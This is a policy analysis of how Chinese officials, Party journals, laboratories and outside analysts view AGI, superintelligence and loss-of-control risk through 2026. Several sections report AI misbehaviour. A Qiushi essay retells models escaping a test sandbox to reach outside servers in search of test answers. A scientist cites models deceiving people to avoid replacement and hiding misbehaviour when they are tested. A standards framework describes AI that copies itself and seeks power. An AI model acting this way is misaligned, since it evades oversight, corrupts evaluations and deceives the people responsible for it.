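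Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, raised 33.5 billion yuan that September and assigned 60% of it to recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网. That share is about 20 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion), equal to a third of the national AI fund's entire capital. A listed company has to answer to its shareholders for how it uses their money, so such announcements carry more weight than interviews.

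Zhipu's definition is broad, however. It covers models that generate and filter their own training data, agents that build and check their own training tasks, and AI that improves the company's computing systems. A laboratory would spend heavily on the first two anyway, since most developers now train on data and tasks that models helped to make. Some of the 20 billion yuan is therefore for ordinary model development under a more ambitious label, much as cities classed chatbots as general AI in 2023.

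### Recruiting and fundraising

AGI talk helps companies hire. Liang said in the 2024 interview that the best people are most attracted by the chance to solve the world's hardest problems. Tang set out his "Touch High" plan for AGI research in a letter to Zhipu employees, as TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reported in July. Founders may well believe what they tell staff, since researchers with offers from several companies would probably notice if the work didn't match what they were told.

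The evidence that fundraising motivates these claims is mixed. Zhang Peng described his loop shortly before Zhipu's listing, and Tang announced his "smallest loop" about a week after the September fundraising, when he had good reason to show investors progress. But the ambition didn't keep the share price up. Yicai reported on 14 September that shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, the two Hong Kong-listed model developers, had fallen sharply, and attributed the fall to the new financing and signs of a slowdown among foreign AI giants.

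DeepSeek is the best evidence that AGI talk is not only for investors. Liang named AGI as the aim when his own hedge fund was paying for the company and he wasn't seeking outside money. He took outside money in 2026, so his later statements will be harder to interpret.

Alibaba's case is different again, because it can pay for its models from its other businesses. Its talk of superintelligence is aimed mainly at customers, as a reason to rent more computing power. But Alibaba is also spending money on developing superintelligence. It has begun training Qwen4 and, according to 李, plans versions with 5 to 10 trillion parameters as steps towards that goal. These would be well above the 2-trillion-parameter threshold reported for the draft export controls, so the state would have a say in whether they leave the country.

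Zhipu has given outsiders the clearest way to check its claims. It has told investors that its next GLM model will train in environments that the current one built. If the new model does the same engineering work with less human help, and its successor improves again, the company will have shown much more than the smallest loop of self-improvement.

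## Loss of control and superintelligence in official risk documents

Two years before Tang Jie of Zhipu warned about human oversight of self-improving AI, a Chinese standards committee described AI that tries to take control from people. Risk documents like the committee's are useful evidence that officials think AI could escape control, because they would not prepare for something they thought impossible. The documents are much weaker evidence of when officials expect it to happen, since governments also plan for pandemics and nuclear accidents without expecting one in any particular year.

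### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Technical Committee 260, which drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 as non-binding guidance. The framework divides AI risks into two groups. Inherent risks (内生安全风险) come from the technology itself and include biased or unexplainable models and poisoned training data. Application risks come from how people use the technology and include data leaks and the use of AI to help make weapons.

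Loss of control comes at the end of the second group, under ethics. The committee wrote that AI might in the future gather outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. This describes a system much closer to superintelligence than to a chatbot. The committee gave no timeline beyond "in the future", however, and most of its remedies deal with problems that existing systems already cause.

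The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, oversaw version 2.0 of the framework, released in September 2025. Version 2.0 includes preventing loss of control among its principles, describes runaway risks that threaten human survival and development, and states that a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence could not be ruled out. It proposes grading risks by how intelligent a system is, where it is used and how widely, and calls for people to be able to step in and cut a system off in extreme cases.

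Version 2.0 of the framework added a group of "derived" risks (衍生), so when Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) in Shanghai in July 2026, he was using the regulators' vocabulary. Arcesati wondered whether "inherent" reflected worry that AI might behave unpredictably. In the framework, the word mostly covers flaws such as bias and opacity, and the 2024 version put runaway AI in a different group. The phrase is weak evidence of a new fear, though Xi's separate remark about forestalling loss of control is better evidence.

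### Emergency planning and the Five-Year Plan

In February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council revised the national emergency plan, which governs how officials prepare for disasters. The revised plan mentions AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Unlike the framework, the plan gives officials duties. But it doesn't define an AI emergency, so the term could cover both a fault in the software running a power grid and an AI that escaped its developers' control.

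The Five-Year Plan's approach to AI safety goes back to the Central Committee's recommendations of October 2025. The Committee called for better laws, policies, application rules and ethical standards for AI. It also listed AI, along with biology, nuclear technology, space and the deep sea, among the emerging fields in which China should strengthen its national security capacity. The other fields are all dangerous without any leap in capability, so AI's place on the list need not reflect concern about superintelligence. The plan's research list includes safety technology and interpretable algorithms, which would help with today's models and with much stronger ones.

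| Document | Risk named | Capability assumed | Action required | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance framework, 2024 | AI becoming uncontrollable | Self-copying, power-seeking AI is possible | Voluntary measures | "In the future" |
| Governance framework 2.0, 2025 | Loss of control that threatens human survival | A sudden leap in intelligence is possible | Voluntary grading, human intervention | None |
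| National emergency plan, 2025 | AI safety incidents | Not stated | Officials must prepare | None |
| Five-Year Plan and the recommendations behind it | AI as a national security field | Not stated | Laws, standards, safety research | 2026 to 2030, the plan's own term |

The strongest assumptions about AI capability appear in non-binding documents. A technical committee can list everything that experts worry about, but an emergency plan has to assign duties that a county official could carry out. This pattern therefore doesn't show whether the leadership privately shares the committee's view.

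### Agents and State Security in 2026

The Cyberspace Administration's initiative on AI agents, released around the Shanghai conference in July 2026, is about global governance. Costigan notes in DigiChina's forum on the conference that it has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Because the initiative is an appeal to other governments, it puts no new duty on Chinese developers. It also doesn't assume AI more capable than what companies already sold, since agents were in wide use by then.

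A week later, the website of *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical journal, published a more vivid discussion of agents, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?) by Zhong Yan (2026). It retold an incident that OpenAI had just disclosed. During a test of hacking skills, two of OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong compared them to a student who breaks out of the exam hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

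Zhong's explanation is close to what an American safety researcher might give. Zhong says the models pursued a goal too single-mindedly, without malice, and illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips. In Zhong's view, making each sentence a model produces safe would not be enough, because hundreds of small steps can add up to something its designers never imagined. Zhong wants agents to have defined powers and limits, with records that let people trace what they did.

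Zhong reports a growing view that loss of control is a "real" risk, but insists that the answer is to speed up governance and "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI. The essay blames the incident on too little attention to safety in the United States. An American accident was a convenient subject for a Party website, and Zhong does not discuss whether Chinese models might cause a similar incident.

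The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency, seems more concerned with what people will do with AI. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on 13 September 2026, when American warnings that AI might destroy humanity were in the news. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) contrasts those warnings with what she sees as Beijing's more immediate fear, that AI could help people tear society apart. This danger doesn't depend on AGI or when it might arrive, and it falls within the ministry's normal work.

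Other outside observers gave similar accounts of the official mood that month. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) argued that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. In *Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy* (2026), David Cowhig, who translates Chinese official texts, argued that leaders have mainly been asking how AI could serve a country guided by Xi's ideology. He calls American doomsday talk a distraction, so he is not a neutral judge of whether Chinese officials take it seriously.

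Chinese state media reported the American warnings. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Global Times report of 10 September on three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within this decade, although they did not describe the threat as imminent. Zhong had likewise quoted Elon Musk's prediction that AI might surpass people by 2030 and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control, followed by a dissenting view from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. In both cases the numbers came from foreigners, and editors were willing to print near dates as long as they were not attributed to Chinese officials.

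### Superintelligence in the *People's Daily*

The Party's main newspaper had already discussed superintelligence at length on 9 January 2026, when it printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) (Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence), a dialogue on page 7 between Peng Fei, one of its commentators, and Zeng Yi. On its web page for the dialogue, the newspaper lists Zeng as a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and head of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. He was also behind the 2021 survey on strong AI. Peng began with the October 2025 international statement that called for a halt to work on superintelligence.

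Zeng defined general AI as an information-processing tool that generalises well and approaches or reaches human intelligence. He said superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and be close to a living thing, with a will of its own and thoughts that people could hardly understand. He then cited research in which leading language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid misbehaviour when they detected that they were being tested. He added that if general AI already behaves like this, superintelligence is a greater worry.

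Zeng defined general AI by human-level or nearly human-level intelligence, yet he used the term for the language models of 2025. He may have thought they were close enough to qualify, or he may have slipped into the broader meaning of general-purpose AI. It is unclear from the dialogue which. He gave no date for superintelligence.

Peng reasonably asked Zeng why superintelligence should be different, since people have learned to manage the harms of every earlier technology. Zeng replied that superintelligence might think independently, and so would not be a tool as earlier technologies were. He said small mismatches between its goals and human values could become catastrophic as its abilities grew. He doubted that the current method of training models on human feedback would work on it, and hoped instead that it could develop its own moral intuition and empathy. He did not explain how anyone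 would bring that about or check that it had happened.

Zeng also called for an efficient international body with the power to act, and said it would be better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety. This is the clearest call for slower development in the Party press of 2026. But Peng had just described some developed countries as pursuing superintelligence at full speed, and Zeng replied that developed countries with advanced technology had a particular duty not to develop it blindly. Readers in Chinese laboratories could easily conclude that the advice was meant for other countries.

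China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published English excerpts from the dialogue on 13 February, with "better slow than sorry" in the headline and a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's. The call to slow down therefore carries only the weight of one scientist's opinion. The choice of subject carries a little more official weight, because the *People's Daily* assigned its own commentator to the dialogue and let Zeng explain misalignment to a mass Party readership.

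### AI as a tool that people must master

In the summer of 2026, Party journals mostly discussed how people could remain the masters of AI. In June, *Hongqi Wengao*, a journal from *Qiushi*'s publisher, ran *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?) by Yang Jianlei (2026), a computer science professor at Beihang University. Yang described AI as statistical modelling. He argued that it has no consciousness, judgement of value or moral responsibility, and that mistaking it for another mind could cause strategic misjudgement. He still wanted systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and wanted AI included in national security planning. These views are consistent, since a tool can be dangerous without being conscious.

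*Qiushi* itself took up the theme in its 15 July issue, with Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* (Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans). Arcesati saw a wide idea of human control in this essay. Sinocism, which translated it, identifies Wen Ping as a pen name. The essay's concerns are that people will surrender their judgement to algorithms, and that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor challenge it. It does not mention superintelligence or use the word 失控 (loss of control). Its proposed remedies are laws on data and algorithms, ethics reviews, company liability and public education.

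Wen's essay has two clues about how Party writing on AI is produced. One sentence, saying that AI remains materialised labour and an extension of human intellect however exquisite its algorithms, is nearly identical to one in Yang's article of the month before. Either Wen copied it or both took it from a common source. Another line says that the more powerful the technology becomes, the more promptly rules must keep pace. Two days later, in Shanghai, Xi used almost the same construction about measures to prevent loss of control. The journal's writers probably had a good idea of what Xi would say, but only his version mentioned loss of control.

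Some commentary on the speech also avoided the phrase "loss of control". Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), dated the day of the speech, kept the references to early warning and to AI as a "trusted tool" but omitted the phrase. Two days later, a *Qiushi* website commentary, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), expanded on Xi's wish for AI to run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. Its examples of risk were biased algorithms, people trapped in narrow information feeds, and misuse of data. It called stability without speed "stagnation", which leaves little room for slowing down.

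Not every Party outlet treated AI as a mere tool. In August, Jiangsu's provincial Party journal *Qunzhong* carried an article by Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University. Tang (2026), in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (Answering the Questions of the Age on AI), wrote that AI already surpasses the strongest human brain in the rigour of its logic and the breadth of its data. He thought it was still far behind in creativity, and declined to say whether intuition, morality and feeling would always belong to people alone. Tang is an international relations scholar, not an authority on what models can do, but his article shows that a Party journal could print such a claim alongside a question about whether people can remain masters of the world.

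### The *Qiushi* essay on an "intelligence explosion"

Qing Yuan (2026) published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance) in *Qiushi*'s issue 22, dated 16 November 2026. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), and that there could even be major safety risks that threaten human survival.

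The author's rank is hard to judge. The journal prints the name 青原 (Qing Yuan) with no post or institution, which suggests a pen name. The essay is not signed 秋石 (Qiu Shi), the best-known house signature, which sounds like the journal's title, or by the editorial department, a signature the editors can use to give a piece more weight. It did appear in the journal itself, though, whereas Zhong's appeared only on the website.

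爆发 means a sudden outbreak or eruption, but *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The technical meaning, a runaway cycle in which AI improves itself, seems more likely, because Qing writes earlier in the essay that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that traditional tests struggle to predict the limits of their abilities. If the looser reading is right, the phrase may just refer to the current boom, which would place the danger to human survival in the present period of development and make the warning more urgent.

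| Party text, 2026 | Author | What AI is or may become | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People's Daily*, January | Named scientist and staff commentator | Superintelligence with its own will | Better to slow slightly |
| *Hongqi Wengao*, June | Named professor | A tool without a mind | Develop fast, on China's own path |
| *Qiushi*, July | Pen name | A tool that may come to dominate people | Rules must keep up |
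| *Qiushi* website, July | Zhong Yan, no post given | Agents that break out to reach a goal | Don't refuse AI; govern it faster |
| *Qiushi*, November | Qing Yuan, no post given | Possible threat to human survival | Innovation and risk control in step |

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the November passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Comparison with the other texts supports him. The concern in the same journal's July issue was that people would lose their judgement, but four months later it was that they would lose their lives. A Central Committee journal is also unlikely to have printed such a sentence by accident three days before Xi was to meet Donald Trump.

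The opposing reading, that the essay is the journal's own view and not a change of policy, also has good support. Articles in Party journals are not binding, and in 2026 these journals published several views of AI that are hard to reconcile. The sentence is also a small part of a long paragraph that covers deepfakes of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The paragraph concludes that no country can contain such risks alone. Qing is arguing for international governance, where China wants a larger role, and a threat to all of humanity is the strongest argument available for it.

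The proposed remedies are much milder than the threat. Qing wants more research on trustworthy AI, shared tools for detecting risks, red lines, and "reasonable" room for industry to experiment. Qing also wants governance to stop trailing behind the technology, but doesn't call for slowing the technology down. The essay proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This starting point suggests that Qing doesn't expect an intelligence explosion within a year or two. But Qing may simply think that nothing more ambitious is achievable, and says that rivalry between the major powers has made joint risk assessment and controls on military AI hard to advance.

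Sheehan is probably right about the outlet, but the idea itself was not new to Chinese officials. The framework had described runaway risks to human survival 14 months earlier. Publication in the Central Committee's journal, rather than a technical document, makes the idea more respectable inside the Party, and local officials who read *Qiushi* for the current line will now have seen it. Qing's sentence adds the claim that frontier models *already* show signs of escaping control, which the incidents of 2026 are enough to explain. It gives no estimate of when AI might match or surpass people.

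### The talks with the United States

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. In July, Lu had described it as still taking shape and thought that safety might be one of the few areas where the two countries' interests overlapped. The two governments use largely different terms. Trump had begun to say "super intelligence" in place of "AI", and on 26 September the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This polite wording doesn't commit Beijing to using the term or to anything else.

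The American term "super intelligence", or SI, is ambiguous in the same way as the Chinese term for general AI. In Washington it now refers to advanced AI of any kind, so an American official who describes an agreement on SI may not be talking about machines far more capable than people.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, as saying that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He presented this as separate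 from the two countries' competition over AI.

China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to jacquesthibs, so the details of the pledge rest mainly on what American officials told reporters. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Neither government has defined "major" or offered a way to check what the other's weapons do. Washington was also tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the time.

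The pledge is broader than the one Xi and Joe Biden made in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also concerns a subject that Qing had described, three days before the meeting, as hard to advance. Both leaders may have wanted a result badly enough to take on a difficult subject early, or they may have found it easy to agree on a principle that neither army would admit to breaking.

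Neither motive requires a belief that AGI is near. Qing worried that automated military command systems shorten the time for decisions, so that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Systems far less capable than AGI could cause such an escalation.

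## How analysts read the evidence

No national Chinese text gives a date for AGI, so outsiders must infer what the leadership expects, and they disagree. Much of the argument is about whether Beijing is "AGI-pilled", slang that ChinaTalk uses for the belief that AI is likely to surpass people at essentially all cognitive work within years rather than decades. The term combines wanting AGI with expecting it soon, and some analysts who seem to contradict each other are discussing different parts of it.

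### Four readings

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argued in October 2025 that AGI was already central to Chinese strategy, though officials seldom named it. His strongest argument is that the Party wants control of every layer of AI, from theory and chips to software and regulation, and that a state with that aim would want the most general systems too, whatever it calls them. Johnson thinks success would let the Party close the gap with American companies and decide how general systems behave and where China exports them.

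CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined scientific papers that Chinese researchers published between 2018 and 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant body of work concerned technologies that could lead to AGI. CSET concluded that Chinese claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

Other analysts think Chinese policy aims at using AI and growing the economy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke made this case in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. Their best evidence is the government's response to models that Zhipu and DeepSeek released in 2024, which they considered a match for the leading Western models. The government promoted AI Plus and showed no sign of a crash programme to build AGI.

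In February 2026, Chan added three reasons why a leadership that cared about AI might still not race. Many people in China doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. Few there think the first country to reach it would gain a permanent advantage. And policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. AI Plus resembles the Internet Plus programme of 2015, and as Chan puts it, "Nobody 'won' the internet." Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone has shown it works. If officials believe this, they could let American companies pay for the discovery.

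ChinaTalk's early 2025 debate ended in favor of its "skeptic" about the government, but ChinaTalk also concluded that the question was badly posed because it treats China as one actor, when founders, investors and policymakers want different things. Zilan Qian's earlier ChinaTalk article, *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, shows how little "AGI" can mean in business. The large online AI guide she studied lists 129 recommended foreign sources, a third of them focused on investment. The academic Haiqing Yu uses a related term for China's approach, "managed pluralism", in the title of Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*.

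The most recent reading came after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests. A later article in The Wire China described the release as another "shock" for people who thought Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier. It blamed the surprise on analysts who had taken Beijing's interest in deployment as proof that China was not AGI-pilled. On this reading, as on Johnson's, use and frontier research go together, but this can be true even if officials don't have AGI as their goal.

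### What each reading predicts

Few of these authors made explicit predictions, so most of the entries below are what their readings imply.

| Evidence | AGI is the goal | Use comes first | No single position | Use and frontier together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan wording | General AI named, with firm verbs | Absent, or meaning versatile AI | Differs by issuing body | Firm verbs for chips and models |
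| Dated goals | Milestones for ability | Dates for adoption only | Dates from cities, none from the centre | Dates for adoption, none for research |
| Budgets | A large fund for frontier training | Money for adopters | Many small pots | Money for chips and laboratories |
| Central programmes | One lead body, pooled chips | Run by economic planners | Overlapping efforts | Support for private laboratories |
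| Treatment of laboratories | State direction, closed models | Free to publish | Mixed signals | Freedom, then closer checks |
| Risk language | Fear of losing AGI to a rival or losing control of it | Fraud, content, jobs | Differs by author | Stronger as models improve |

The record to December 2026 favours no single column.

| Evidence | What happened | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Plan wording | One weakly worded clause on general AI; strong language on chips | Use and frontier together |
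| Dated goals | National dates for adoption; undefined 2025 dates in Beijing and Anhui | Use comes first; no single position |
| Budgets | Mostly chips, with small stakes in model developers | Use and frontier together |
| Central programmes | AI Plus; no known AGI programme | Use comes first |
| Treatment of laboratories | Open release continues, with new export registration | Use and frontier together |
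| Risk language | Xi on loss of control; a Party journal on human survival | Not decisive |

Johnson's reading has the least support in the evidence on dates, money and programmes, where a central goal should be easiest to see. He could reply that an unstated goal would leave few public traces, which is possible but makes his reading harder to test.

In the short run, Johnson expected more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. Some cities have since set targets for computing power and adoption, but the Five-Year Plan set no numerical target for AI computing power and no target for model capability. In the medium term, he expected national programmes to build large models into the economy and public services. The sector plans under AI Plus fit this forecast well, but anyone who thought the policy was about using AI would also have predicted them.

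Chan named three things that would change his mind: a rush to import American chips, a move to centralise computing power, and a turn away from open-source models. Beijing has instead limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. There has been some movement on computing power. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Schaefer read the plan as reasserting central authority over where data centres go, but to prevent waste rather than to pool chips for one project. Open-source releases remain possible, but the draft export controls would give the commerce ministry notice of each one.

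The third indicator, open release, is less reliable than it looks. A company that is behind has good reasons to publish its models even if it badly wants AGI, and DeepSeek both publishes its models and wants AGI. Official tolerance of open release is therefore better evidence of when officials expect AGI than of whether they want it.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* gave the most specific forecasts of how Beijing would treat Chinese laboratories. Its contributors estimated what the state would do when one of them matched Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed the White House. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, put 65% on a staged release that gave ministries access first, 20% on an ordinary open release and 15% on the state keeping the full model for itself. Aqib Zakaria put the chance of the last outcome at 10%, and Lily Ottinger put it at 20%.

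Irene Zhang gave it 45%, the most of any outcome. She noted that the Mao-era nuclear programme was secret for years, and that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's AI computing power, since satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building. This weakens the argument that outsiders would notice a very large hidden cluster. Her own doubt was about people, because China has few star AI researchers and they know one another.

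All four forecasts concern a model that is dangerous because it can hack. Security officials might take over such a model without believing in AGI, so even a takeover would be ambiguous evidence for Johnson.

Officials' warnings about AI risk do little to show which reading is right. ChinaTalk's believer argued that nobody worries about AI threatening humanity without believing in transformative AI. That holds for the most extreme warnings, but officials can worry about escaped agents or AI-assisted cyberattacks without any view on AGI. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers don't need to be AGI-pilled to take large-scale risks more seriously.

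A bolder American forecast, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that China would recognise the importance of AGI by the middle of 2026. By then, a private company had released Kimi K3 and Xi had spoken about keeping AI under human control, but the government had not announced a national AGI programme.

### Weak steps in the arguments

The main weakness in Johnson's argument is his reading of the word "frontier". He writes that in the Party's vocabulary it has always included AGI models, and relies on the 2017 plan's single phrase about general AI. Under that definition, almost any later call for frontier or basic research counts as support for AGI. In 2018, for example, Xi urged scientists to venture into the uncharted zones of AI, and Johnson says that this blueprint "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". Xi may have had such ambitions, but a leader who wanted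 better chips, machine translation and medical imaging could have used the same words.

Johnson also too readily treats what companies do and say as evidence of the state's views. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model and Eddie Wu's speech on superintelligence as signs that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary", but Wu was speaking for Alibaba at its own cloud conference. Johnson's article helpfully prints the Chinese beside most of his translations, so readers can check whether a passage mentions general AI.

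The CSET study has a similar gap. Papers show what scientists are working on, and perhaps what grant committees will fund, but not whether national leaders share the scientists' aim. Research on the precursors of AGI also often has other uses.

The opposing camp relies heavily on what official documents omit. The AI Plus opinions of August 2025 left out general AI, but the Five-Year Plan included it seven months later. In February, Chan took "general AI" to mean general-purpose AI, but Qian argues that readers can no longer safely do so since the plan.

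The camp's other main evidence is spending, which American chip controls partly limit. Chan, who makes this point in a Brookings commentary, accounts for it by looking at choices Beijing can still make. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke don't address it when they cite the absence of a Manhattan-type project.

They plausibly claim that most influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, but they name none of these advisers. Chan has the opposite problem to Johnson. He explains official attitudes partly through remarks by Yao and another speaker at an AGI conference, though neither spoke for the government.

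Toner saw little interest in AGI behind the choice of Zheng Nanning to lecture the Politburo in April 2025, but Qian calls the lecture the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists reaching the top leadership. According to Qian, Zheng understands AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. The two accounts are compatible if Toner means the language-model route to AGI and Qian means a route through robots. Either way, Zheng's views are weak evidence of what he told the Politburo.

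The reading based on Kimi K3 corrects a mistake about laboratories, but it does not show what officials believe. Moonshot, a private company that competes for customers, would want a strong model whatever the Politburo thought. The Axios headline also overstates the result. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Schneider noted that K3 had still not reached the Mythos level.

Treating China as many actors avoids most of these errors, but analysts can also use it as an excuse for not answering the question. A few dozen people decide whether to pool the country's chips or take over a laboratory, so their views matter more than those of founders or city officials. Whether or not it is correct, Qian's description of them as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" is about the people who make these decisions.

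### Interests behind the readings

American AI companies gain from the belief that China is racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe how companies have cited the race when asking for new energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg columnist who thought China's advances could be a "gift" to American firms arguing against regulation.

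The companies' interests aren't uniform, however. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier development, and China would be an obstacle to that if it can't be stopped. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes the usual objection that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't.

Security think tanks have an incentive to emphasize threats, since governments and donors pay for research on serious rivals. Johnson's conclusion that AGI is a contest between political systems suits Jamestown's audience, and CSET's study stresses the need to keep monitoring Chinese AI, which CSET itself does. This is a reason to check their translations, which readers can do, but not to dismiss their work.

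Analysts who favour cooperation also have a stake in how the evidence is read. Ó hÉigeartaigh works on AI risk, and he and Loke say openly that if China isn't racing, the United States has an opportunity to work with it. Chan uses his reading to ask whether America is running the right race. Both arguments would be weaker if Johnson were right.

Beijing benefits from appearing restrained about AGI. Chan notes that fear of China reaching AGI first became a key rationale for American chip controls, so a reputation for caring only about using AI in places like factories and hospitals could help China get chips. That reputation also fits the image of China as a generous supplier of AI to developing countries. Official statements to foreigners therefore warrant more skepticism than budgets and instructions to provinces, which officials write mainly for the people who have to carry them out.

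Beijing presents itself as restrained in some respects, but *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the American slowdown proposals as "fearmongering" and that state media called them a "Cold War playbook". A country that is behind has reason to reject a pause whether it wants AGI or only better industrial software. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition.

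Two of the rival readings emphasise the Party's interest in control. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that Beijing's vision resists a form of AGI in which models train themselves beyond human control. It adds that "human control" in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. Johnson likewise expects the Party to bind general systems to its rule. He thinks this makes AGI attractive to the leadership, whereas Chatham House describes a kind of AGI that the leadership would want to prevent.

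### Who has changed their view

On 30 August 2026, six weeks after Kimi K3, Chan still wrote that Chinese policymakers were not AGI-pilled. He now puts more emphasis on risk and wants Beijing to treat AI safety as a domestic priority, as it came to treat climate change after a 2006 government study found that warming threatened China's food supply.

Qian's view has shifted further. Her earlier article presented AGI in China largely as a business buzzword, but in 2026 she wrote that the comfortable view of China as uninterested in AGI was becoming harder to sustain. The shift is partly a change of subject, since the earlier article covers an online community and the later one covers mostly scientists and laboratory heads. She also warns against measuring China's determination by how often AGI appears in plans and speeches, because laboratories can automate research without using the term.

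Thompson, an American journalist who interviewed a dozen specialists in September 2026, reports that the old certainty about China is weakening. His evidence concerns laboratories, and includes a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which Liang Wenfeng showed his commitment to AGI. Chorzempa told him that Chinese firms are more AGI-pilled than most people believe, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. Chorzempa expects these firms to follow American laboratories closely and rely on the American work on alignment and security. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, although Alibaba at least doesn't fit that description.

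Analysts' views of the government have shifted less. Sheehan told Thompson that AI is now "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders care most about. He also said they judge each new development without assuming it leads to AGI, whereas Americans ask whether every advance means AGI is close. If he is right, the leaders have no firm decision against AGI to reverse, and a serious accident or a startling Chinese model could change their minds quickly.

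Schneider expects something similar. In July 2026 he described Beijing as treating AI as a "normal technology", and read its reluctance to buy American chips as a sign of long timelines. In the same conversation he said that this view could be three months away from being "spectacularly wrong", and that he didn't doubt that the government could change if it met something more frightening.
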